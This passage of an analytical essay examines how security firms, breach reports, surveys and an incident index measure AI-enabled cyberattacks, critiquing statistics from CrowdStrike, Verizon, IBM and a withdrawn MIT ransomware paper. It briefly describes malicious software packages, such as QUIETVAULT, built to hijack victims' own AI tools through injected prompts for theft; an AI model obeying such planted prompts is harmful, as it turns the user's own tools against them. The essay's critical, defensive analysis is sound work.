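The 89% also does not show that AI made these groups more active. CrowdStrike says that most attackers who adopted AI carried out more attacks than before, but it gives no growth figure for groups that did not adopt it. Some growth was evidently common. For example, activity by China-linked groups rose by 38%, whether or not they used AI.

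The choice of groups could also produce a measured increase by itself. Suppose traces of AI use show up in 2% of every group's attacks. Analysts would have a 10% chance of finding any in a group that attacked five times in 2025, but a 98% chance in a group that attacked 200 times. A list of groups seen using AI in 2025 would contain mostly groups that were busy that year, and busy groups are more likely to have grown since the year before. If CrowdStrike chose its groups this way, it would have found an increase even if AI made no difference.

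The press release changes another figure more seriously. The full report gives a 42% increase in the number of zero-days that attackers exploited before public disclosure. The release instead states that "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure", which turns a growth rate into a share. Nothing in the full report supports that claim.

The release also describes attackers injecting malicious prompts into AI tools "at more than 90 organizations". The full report says that CrowdStrike helped more than 90 customers whose systems were running altered software packages. The code in these packages, like QUIETVAULT, was designed to use victims' own AI tools for theft. The figure therefore counts organisations where the code ran. It does not show how many had such a tool installed, or how often the tool carried out the prompts.

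CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long a criminal takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. The average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025, and CrowdStrike links this to AI in its release. But the average had already fallen from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, before attackers had today's chatbots, and 50 minutes of the 69-minute drop since 2021 had happened by 2024. The 2025 drop was the largest in percentage terms, so AI may have contributed, but the average doesn't show how much was due to AI rather than stolen passwords or better-organised criminals.

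### Verizon's 31%

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives no figure for the share of breaches that involved AI. It combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. According to its summary, it covers more than 31,000 incidents between October 2024 and November 2025. More than 22,000 of these were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised person.

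The headline finding was that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% the year before. Some readers presented this as a figure about AI. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials as a cause of breaches. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, linked 31% of breaches to AI-assisted exploitation and attacks.

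Verizon had not established how attackers found any of these flaws. The mistake is understandable, because the company discussed AI and vulnerability exploitation together. In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), an executive describes the speed of cyber threats as "driven by AI and faster vulnerability exploitation".

The rise from 20% to 31% in the share for exploited flaws may partly reflect changes in how Verizon collected its data. The company gained contributors and improved its bulk collection of data on major extortion and espionage campaigns. Such a campaign can hit hundreds of victims through one flaw in a popular product, so collecting more of these cases could raise the share.

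Verizon reported that the share of breaches that began with stolen or guessed credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but a third of that fall came from a change in its categories. It had added a category for pretexting, in which an attacker talks a victim into helping, often by phone. Without the new category, the share for credentials would have been 16%.

### IBM's one in four

According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), attackers used AI in a quarter of malicious breaches, mostly to impersonate people or in malware. This was 56% more than the year before. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data from 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026.

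If the share of malicious breaches involving AI rose by 56% to about 25%, it was previously about 16%. This rise in the share does not mean that the number of attacks with AI rose by 56%. If malicious breaches had fallen from 1,000 to 600 and those involving AI from 160 to 150, the share would still have risen from 16% to 25%. Yet IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) states that "AI-driven attacks increased by 56%".

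All 602 organisations in the study had been breached, so it cannot show how common breaches are. It also leaves out the smallest and largest breaches. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* gives the range as 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records, which excludes thefts as large as the Mexican one.

The share also depends on what victims know. In IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), organisations "reported experiencing" such attacks. As with the FBI's complaints, some victims will miss the use of AI and others will wrongly suspect it. Wrong suspicions probably became more common as AI attacks became better known, which would raise the share.

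IBM also found that breaches in which attackers used AI cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, and concluded that AI adds about $1 million. Part of the difference may come from the victims' industries, since AI-driven attacks were concentrated in financial services and energy, where the average breach cost $6.3 million and $5.2 million. A bank's breach would probably be expensive whether or not the attacker used AI.

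More than 20% of the organisations in the same study reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications, and those involving prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average. Almost no such losses are publicly documented. Victims may be telling Ponemon about cases they keep from the public, or they may be using the term "prompt injection" loosely. The figure is a reason to look for unpublished cases, but it is poor evidence of how many there are because IBM does not say how many breaches the average includes.

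### The index of published attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* comes closer to counting attacks that used AI, because each entry is one operation in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that AI was used. Its totals have risen steeply.

| Year | Entries | AI did some of the attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | None | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | None | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

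At the same rate, 2026 would end with about 200 entries, two and a half times the 2025 total. But the editors warn that they count published reports, which depend on what people noticed and wrote up. If 1,000 attacks with AI had taken place each year and publishers had described 8% of them in 2025 and 18% in 2026, the total would have risen from 80 to 180 with no increase in attacks.

Press interest can raise that percentage. Once AI attacks are news, reporters ask victims whether AI was involved, and security firms have a reason to look for traces of it in cases where they would once not have mentioned it. Firms may also write up small cases they would previously have ignored. A single disclosure can add several entries. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 concern state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and all five are dated February, almost certainly because one announcement covered them all.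 The editors try to update the index daily, so they probably also find recent reports more easily than old ones.

Delays in disclosure, by contrast, make the current count too low. Gambit Security described the Mexican breach about two months after it began, so the total for 2026 will probably grow as more of the autumn's attacks become public.

Because 70% of the entries have only one independent publisher, the total can also depend heavily on how often a few companies publish. If one of them starts a monthly report, the number of entries will rise even if the number of attacks does not.

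The entries also vary in kind. All five from 2023 involve a cloned voice or an altered face, and one is a fake kidnapping. The index counts each of these as one incident, and counts a theft from nine government agencies as one too, so it cannot measure how much harm AI attacks did.

The change in AI's role is better evidence than the rise in the total. If publishers had only become more interested in every kind of AI attack, the share of cases in which AI did some of the work would have stayed at about 16%. Instead, these cases rose from 13 to 79, while those in which AI only assisted a person rose from 67 to 98.

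Agents very probably did take on more of the work. Publishers have probably also shifted somewhat towards stories about agents, and may no longer report on a group that used a chatbot to write emails. But this shift could explain the whole change only if an agent attack's chance of publication, relative to that of other AI attacks, had become about four times as high in a year ((79/98) ÷ (13/67) = 4.2), which is unlikely. The 45% is still a share of published cases, and agents' share of all attacks with AI could be far lower.

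### The opinions of security managers

Surveys produce the highest percentages. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 73% of respondents said that AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact on their organisation, and 87% agreed that AI was significantly increasing the sophistication and success rate of malware. Darktrace, a British security firm, describes the respondents as security leaders and professionals. The report's chapter on threats does not give the number of respondents or explain how the firm chose them.

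The 73% is the share of respondents who reported a significant impact from AI threats, not the share of organisations that attackers had hit using AI. A manager who had bought new software or retrained staff because of such threats could truthfully report a significant impact without having suffered an attack. In the same survey, 92% agreed that AI threats were forcing them to upgrade their defences significantly.

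The respondents also had little basis for judging how often malware succeeds. They would have needed to know which malware a model had helped write and how often it failed at other companies. Most were probably repeating what they had read, some of it in reports like those described above.

Opinions can also change independently of attacks. Darktrace asked people whether they agreed that they were not adequately prepared for AI-powered threats, and 60% agreed in 2024, 45% in 2025 and 46% in 2026. Nearly every other source described the danger as growing over that period, so the drop probably came from people getting used to the subject or buying products that reassured them.

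IBM's data suggest that news can influence managers more than experience does. In the main study, 64% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their own breach. Ponemon asked the same organisations again in May 2026 and got 456 replies. This time, 85% said they planned to spend more after learning what the most advanced models could do in cyberattacks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a quarter of the organisations did not reply and only 356 had heard of such models. Still, many of these organisations evidently had not planned to spend more until they heard about the models.

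Surveys measure some things well, such as what managers worry about and what they intend to buy. Half of Darktrace's respondents named highly personalised phishing as a top concern, which is useful for planning staff training but does not show whether such phishing works.

### Comparisons that the data allow

The four growth figures are easy to mistake for measurements of the same thing.

| Source | Growth | Between | What grew |
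|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 89% | 2024 and 2025 | Attacks by groups that use AI, probably including attacks without it |
| IBM | 56% | The previous study and the year to February 2026 | Share of malicious breaches that victims linked to AI |
| Guru and colleagues | 67% | Two halves of the year to March 2026 | Share of selected banned accounts with a medium or higher score |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | 121% | 2025 and most of 2026 | Published cases |

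These figures measure different things over different periods, so one cannot be used to confirm another, and averaging them would be meaningless. The number of ARTEX consoles, which grew much faster than any of these figures, measures something else.

Counts of what attackers ask a model for are more useful when compared with what happens to victims, as Verizon did with Anthropic's data. Of the 837 observations in which attackers used Claude for help getting into systems, 44% concerned phishing. Verizon had also reported that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. If AI help made phishing much more successful against companies, phishing's share of breaches would probably have grown, but it stayed at 16%.

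Verizon suggests that AI brings weak writers up to an ordinary standard, which may not fool more people. That is plausible, but a share can also stay flat while the number of cases grows, if other kinds of attack grow just as fast. The data leave out fraud against individuals. The comparison is evidence against a dramatic effect on company breaches up to November 2025, but it does not contradict the experiment in which AI-written emails got clicks as often as the experts' email did.

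Software flaws accounted for 32% of the observations in Anthropic's data about how attackers gain access, and their share of breaches in Verizon's data rose. AI may have contributed to that rise, but the agreement between the two datasets is weak evidence of this, because Verizon changed its data collection and cannot connect any of Anthropic's accounts to a particular breach.

Verizon also checked whether AI was leading attackers to unusual methods. It counted how many of the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue use each technique in Anthropic's data. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one program or tool. CrowdStrike judged from its own cases that AI mainly improves existing methods, and the NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the attacks reported to it. Three publishers with different kinds of evidence agree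 that attackers using AI mostly rely on known methods, which makes this one of the better-supported conclusions about AI attacks.

A catalogue of known techniques cannot reveal one that is missing from it, and Verizon itself distinguishes "rare" from "novel". The data show that attackers mostly ask for help with familiar steps, but would not reveal a new way of combining those steps, which Guru and colleagues consider the most dangerous aspect of GTG-1002.

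The index and the account study also agree that AI moved towards hands-on work. They are not fully independent, because Anthropic publishes some of the cases such an index collects. But the study also draws on hundreds of accounts that never became news, so press interest cannot explain its result. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size. Verizon's breach data end in November 2025, before ARTEX existed, so they cannot yet show whether the change led to more successful break-ins.

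## Why commercial threat reports give a partial picture

A security firm sees mainly attacks on its paying customers and makes only some of those public, so even a carefully counted figure leaves out some attacks. Most of the research on this problem covers public reports, paid data and surveys from 2018 or earlier, before current AI, so it describes the industry's general habits rather than its reporting on AI.

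### What firms choose to publish

Firms that sell threat intelligence usually offer free public reports, fuller private reports for subscribers, and protection services. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, argue that the free reports are mainly advertising for the other two. A firm can't easily prove that its products stop attacks, but it can show that its analysts are good by publishing a detailed account of a difficult investigation. Maschmeyer and colleagues therefore expected firms to prefer reporting on attacks with a new method, a rich or prominent victim and a well-known attacker, preferably from a country that their customers regard as an adversary.

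One study examined 700 public threat reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the firms' reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, and only 22 made them their main subject. Just eight followed the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had documented its use against civil society in 22 countries.

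Nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society, so a low share of reports covering those attacks doesn't prove neglect. Reports on the Russian group APT28 are better evidence. In one of its phishing campaigns, civil society made up 21% of the targets, close behind governments at 24%, and another investigation put civil society's share at 36%. But only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society.

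The firms also blamed a narrow set of countries. Of the 40 campaigns against civil society that they attributed to a state, they attributed 35 to China, Russia or Iran. The independent reports attributed six campaigns to these three countries and 11 to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that independent centres are biased towards civil society, and one of the colleagues, Deibert, directs such a centre, the Citizen Lab. The comparison shows that the firms missed or ignored some attacks, but it doesn't show which set of reports is closer to the true proportions.

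The same preferences probably affect reporting on AI. The state-linked groups in Google's AI reports come mostly from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These countries do run large hacking operations, but if a US ally used AI to spy on its critics, a commercial report would be less likely to mention it. Firms also prefer to report new methods, so they are more likely to write about the first group to have a model choose malware's next step than about yet another group that used one to correct a script. Published cases can therefore make attackers' use of AI look more inventive and less common than it is.

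### Two vendors, the same attackers

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) found that when two leading vendors tracked the same group, their data did not have much in common. Licences forbid customers to share paid intelligence with researchers, so one of the authors worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both vendors. The vendors' data from 2013 to 2018 included 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators of compromise.

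Both vendors claimed to track 22 of the same groups. For the average group, only 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domain names and 2.5% of the malware fingerprints appeared in both vendors' data. A separate comparison covered their whole feeds over five months. On average, the slower vendor listed a shared indicator more than a month after the faster one, but this result is based on only 44 indicators.

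A simple model shows how much the vendors could be missing. Suppose each vendor independently finds a share c of a group's indicators. Both then find c² of them, and at least one finds 2c − c². The overlap, as a share of everything found, is

s = c² / (2c − c²) = c / (2 − c), so c = 2s / (1 + s).

An overlap of 4% gives c = 7.7%, and 2.5% gives 4.9%. Each vendor would be missing more than nine-tenths of the traces.

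The real figure may be better, because the vendors' findings are not independent. If one vendor protects mostly European banks and the other mostly American agencies, their findings could overlap very little even if together they saw much of the activity. Firms also disagree about which attacks belong to which group, which lowers the overlap. Whatever the reason, an overlap of 4% still means that at least one vendor lacked 48% or more of what the two had found together.

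Cheaper data had similar problems. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li et al., 2019) measured a broad range of free and commercial feeds and found significant limits on using them for their stated purposes. Summarising this and other research, Bouwman and colleagues write that two feeds often share very little and never more than 10% of their entries. The paid services in Li's study cost up to $10,000 a year and mostly repackaged free or cheap data. High-end vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000, but their coverage was also far from complete.

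Established systems may be especially likely to miss attacks that use a new theme. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat, 2022) studied a community that shared threat information during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems had already detected only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19 when the community listed them, compared with 58.4% of all the domains on its list.

Firms may have become better at finding and sharing such data since 2018. But most of the attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* still have only one independent publisher, so readers usually have no second account to compare. Firms may see different attacks, or they may not bother to write about a competitor's discovery.

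### What outsiders cannot check

Vendors often have good reasons to withhold evidence. They vet their customers to make it harder for attackers to learn that they have been detected. Victims fear lawsuits and embarrassment, and the firms that investigate break-ins usually have to keep their clients' secrets. Bouwman and colleagues found that most vendors publish a small fraction of their reports as marketing, without the indicators that paying customers receive. The public therefore lacks the data needed to test the reports' conclusions.

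When a company withholds details, readers can't easily tell a well-supported claim from a careless one. Google withheld details of the May zero-day, for example, and may have done so to protect an investigation or the users of the affected software.

### How a few answers can dominate a survey

Surveys avoid some of this secrecy by asking victims directly. But Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, showed that one or two answers can supply most of an estimate of losses. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate losses among 200 million. Each answer then stands for 200,000 people, so one person who reports losing $50,000 adds

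$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

to the total. The person may be lying or mistaken, or may simply be an unusual case. In a US government survey of identity theft from 2006, researchers discarded two of about 5,000 answers as unreliable. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the estimate.

Errors in reported losses do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but anyone can exaggerate a large one. Victims may also be more likely to answer surveys. If half of victims respond but only a tenth of other people do, a rare crime will look about five times as common as it is.

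False reports matter most when the real event is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have used prompt injection against 2% of companies, and that 5% of the others wrongly believe they have been victims. Among 1,000 companies, 20 would correctly report an attack and 49 would mistakenly report one.

IBM's breach study leaves out the largest breaches, which reduces the effect of extreme cases, but its average cost for breaches involving prompt injection could still depend on a few answers. A median would help because one huge loss hardly affects it. In an older set of complaints to the FBI, the average loss was $5,580 and the median was $575. The FBI's average for AI-related complaints may also be far above what a typical victim lost.

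### The withdrawn ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper published in April 2025 by the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, who wrote it, came from MIT and Safe Security, a company that sells software for measuring cyber risk.

The paper labelled eight ransomware groups "AI-enabled" without defining the term. It then counted every attack recorded for those groups and did not check each one for signs of AI. The eight groups accounted for 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%. CrowdStrike's 89% growth figure probably counts attacks in much the same way, but CrowdStrike at least described them as attacks by groups that use AI.

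The total was also wrong. Siegel and colleagues presented 2,811 as the number of all recorded ransomware events, but a later table in their paper lists ten groups whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The total therefore seems to leave out every other ransomware group. The table also describes all ten as associated with AI, including Play and Medusa, the two missing from the 2,272, which would have made the share 100%. The 80.83% is the share of attacks by ten selected groups that came from eight of them, so it provides no information about ransomware in general.

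The labels also had little support. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and Black Basta, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks (75%), the paper cites CISA advisories. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mention AI. For Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title warns of AI-driven attacks in 2025, although the attacks the paper counted took place in 2024.

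In October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it gave no evidence for describing nearly every major ransomware group as using AI, including REvil, which was active before the boom in generative AI. MIT had removed the paper by 31 October. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), a note in its place said that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said the main points were that ransomware groups' use of AI was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". That position is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*.

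Some critics also claimed more than they could know. Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and other experienced investigators agreed. But investigators of a break-in seldom see what the attacker typed into a chatbot, so they could easily miss a model's help with an email or a script. The critics showed that the 80% had no basis, but not that the true figure was close to zero.

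The paper urged companies to adopt AI for managing cyber risk, which suited Safe Security, and cited an article by the company about its own product. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Safe Security, one of them a co-founder. The MIT programme that published the paper is a consortium that companies pay to take part in. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that Safe Security funded the collaboration and that, according to observers, two MIT professors sat on its board. None of this proves that anyone deliberately distorted the result. But many readers probably took MIT's name as a sign of independent review, which this working paper did not have. Gooding's article appeared on the website of Socket, which also sells security products.

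### One source, many reports

The 80% figure spread for months before the criticism. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that it came from "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar had also reported the claim. Its later article on the paper's withdrawal said "several outlets" had cited the paper but did not mention its own earlier story by the same writer, as Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out. Someone who searched for the figure that autumn would have found several publications repeating it from the same source.

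Technical data can also seem more independently confirmed than it is. Bouwman and colleagues found that 83% of the internet addresses in one free feed, CINSscore, also appeared in another, AlienVault. They had chosen their free feeds partly because other feeds often reuse them, so some of this overlap may be copying, and an address listed in both feeds may come from a single observation.

Gaps in security firms' data can also carry over into outside research. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI increases the harm from nine types of attack. It starts with the risk without AI, based on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage.

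If the threat intelligence covers only half of the attackers, the estimate of total harm could be about half what it should be. The estimated percentage increase in harm from AI would be more reliable, because the same error affects the figures with and without AI. But if the missing attackers use AI more or less than the known ones, the percentage will be wrong too. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

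### The case for trusting the firms

Without commercial reports, the public would know very little about these attacks. Firms have logs, malware and access to victims' networks that universities and journalists rarely get. They also tell their customers more than they tell the public. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence, mostly in the Netherlands. Many could put questions to the vendor's analysts, so they could challenge claims that everyone else had to take on trust. Their contracts often allowed about ten questions a year, and one customer had half of an analyst's working time.

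A firm that invents or exaggerates attacks also risks losing these customers. But the interviews suggest that this risk discourages false alarms more than omissions. Customers liked small, selective feeds because these saved analysts' time, and worried much less about what the feeds missed. Few measured a feed's quality systematically. A firm's reputation is therefore better evidence that its reports are true than that they cover everything important.

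Firms may also know more about neglected victims than they publish. In the two vendors' paid reports, civil society was the third most covered sector, after government and finance. Third place can still mean a small share, so this is consistent with the findings of Maschmeyer and colleagues. But it suggests that some of the neglect comes from firms choosing what to publish, rather than failing to notice the attacks.

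Government agencies have supported parts of the firms' account. The NCSC also saw a rise in attacks that use AI, and CERT-EU reportedly identified ARTEX in the attack on the European Commission. Such support is strongest when an agency has its own evidence, but the FBI had none for its count of ARTEX consoles.

### Companies that sell the model

A model provider sells the tool whose misuse it reports, so its reporting could be biased in either direction. A story about skilled hackers can serve as advertising for the model they used, as the dispute over GTG-1002 showed. But it may also frighten customers and encourage regulation, which gives the provider reasons not to publish it. Outsiders cannot tell how many cases a provider has withheld.

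Security firms can check each other's reports to some extent, because several of them may have a copy of the same malware. An AI provider's competitors don't have its logs, so they can't check its reports in this way. The provider also decides which accounts to ban, which of those to describe and how dangerous to call them. It could make its reports more credible by letting an outside body examine a random sample of banned accounts in confidence and publish how often that body agreed with the provider.

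Readers can give more weight to statements that embarrass the provider, while accusations against a competitor need more independent evidence. Google can check its logs against other evidence, but it also sells security products and investigations, so it has more to gain from an alarming report.

### What criminals tell each other

Criminal forums show attackers' own opinions, including those of attackers whose victims can't afford protection. When Sophos returned to several forums a year after first studying them, many criminals were still sceptical of generative AI, although their attitudes had shifted slightly. This finding is more credible coming from a security firm because it does little to sell protection against AI attacks.

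But forums also give a partial picture. State hackers have little reason to post there, sellers exaggerate, and a criminal who finds a profitable method may keep it secret. Sophos's finding predates ARTEX, so it is poor evidence of what criminals thought in late 2026. Academic collections can make claims about forums easier to check. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, for example, shares the forum posts it gathers with other researchers, who can repeat an analysis instead of relying on a vendor's summary.

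### Questions to ask of a report

These questions help with any report on AI attacks:

- Which attacks could the publisher see, and which victims or attackers would it miss?
- Did it observe the use of AI directly or infer it?
- What does each figure count, and out of what total?
- Could another investigator check the claim with the details provided?
- Do other sources that agree have their own evidence?
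- What does the publisher sell, and would it have published the opposite finding?
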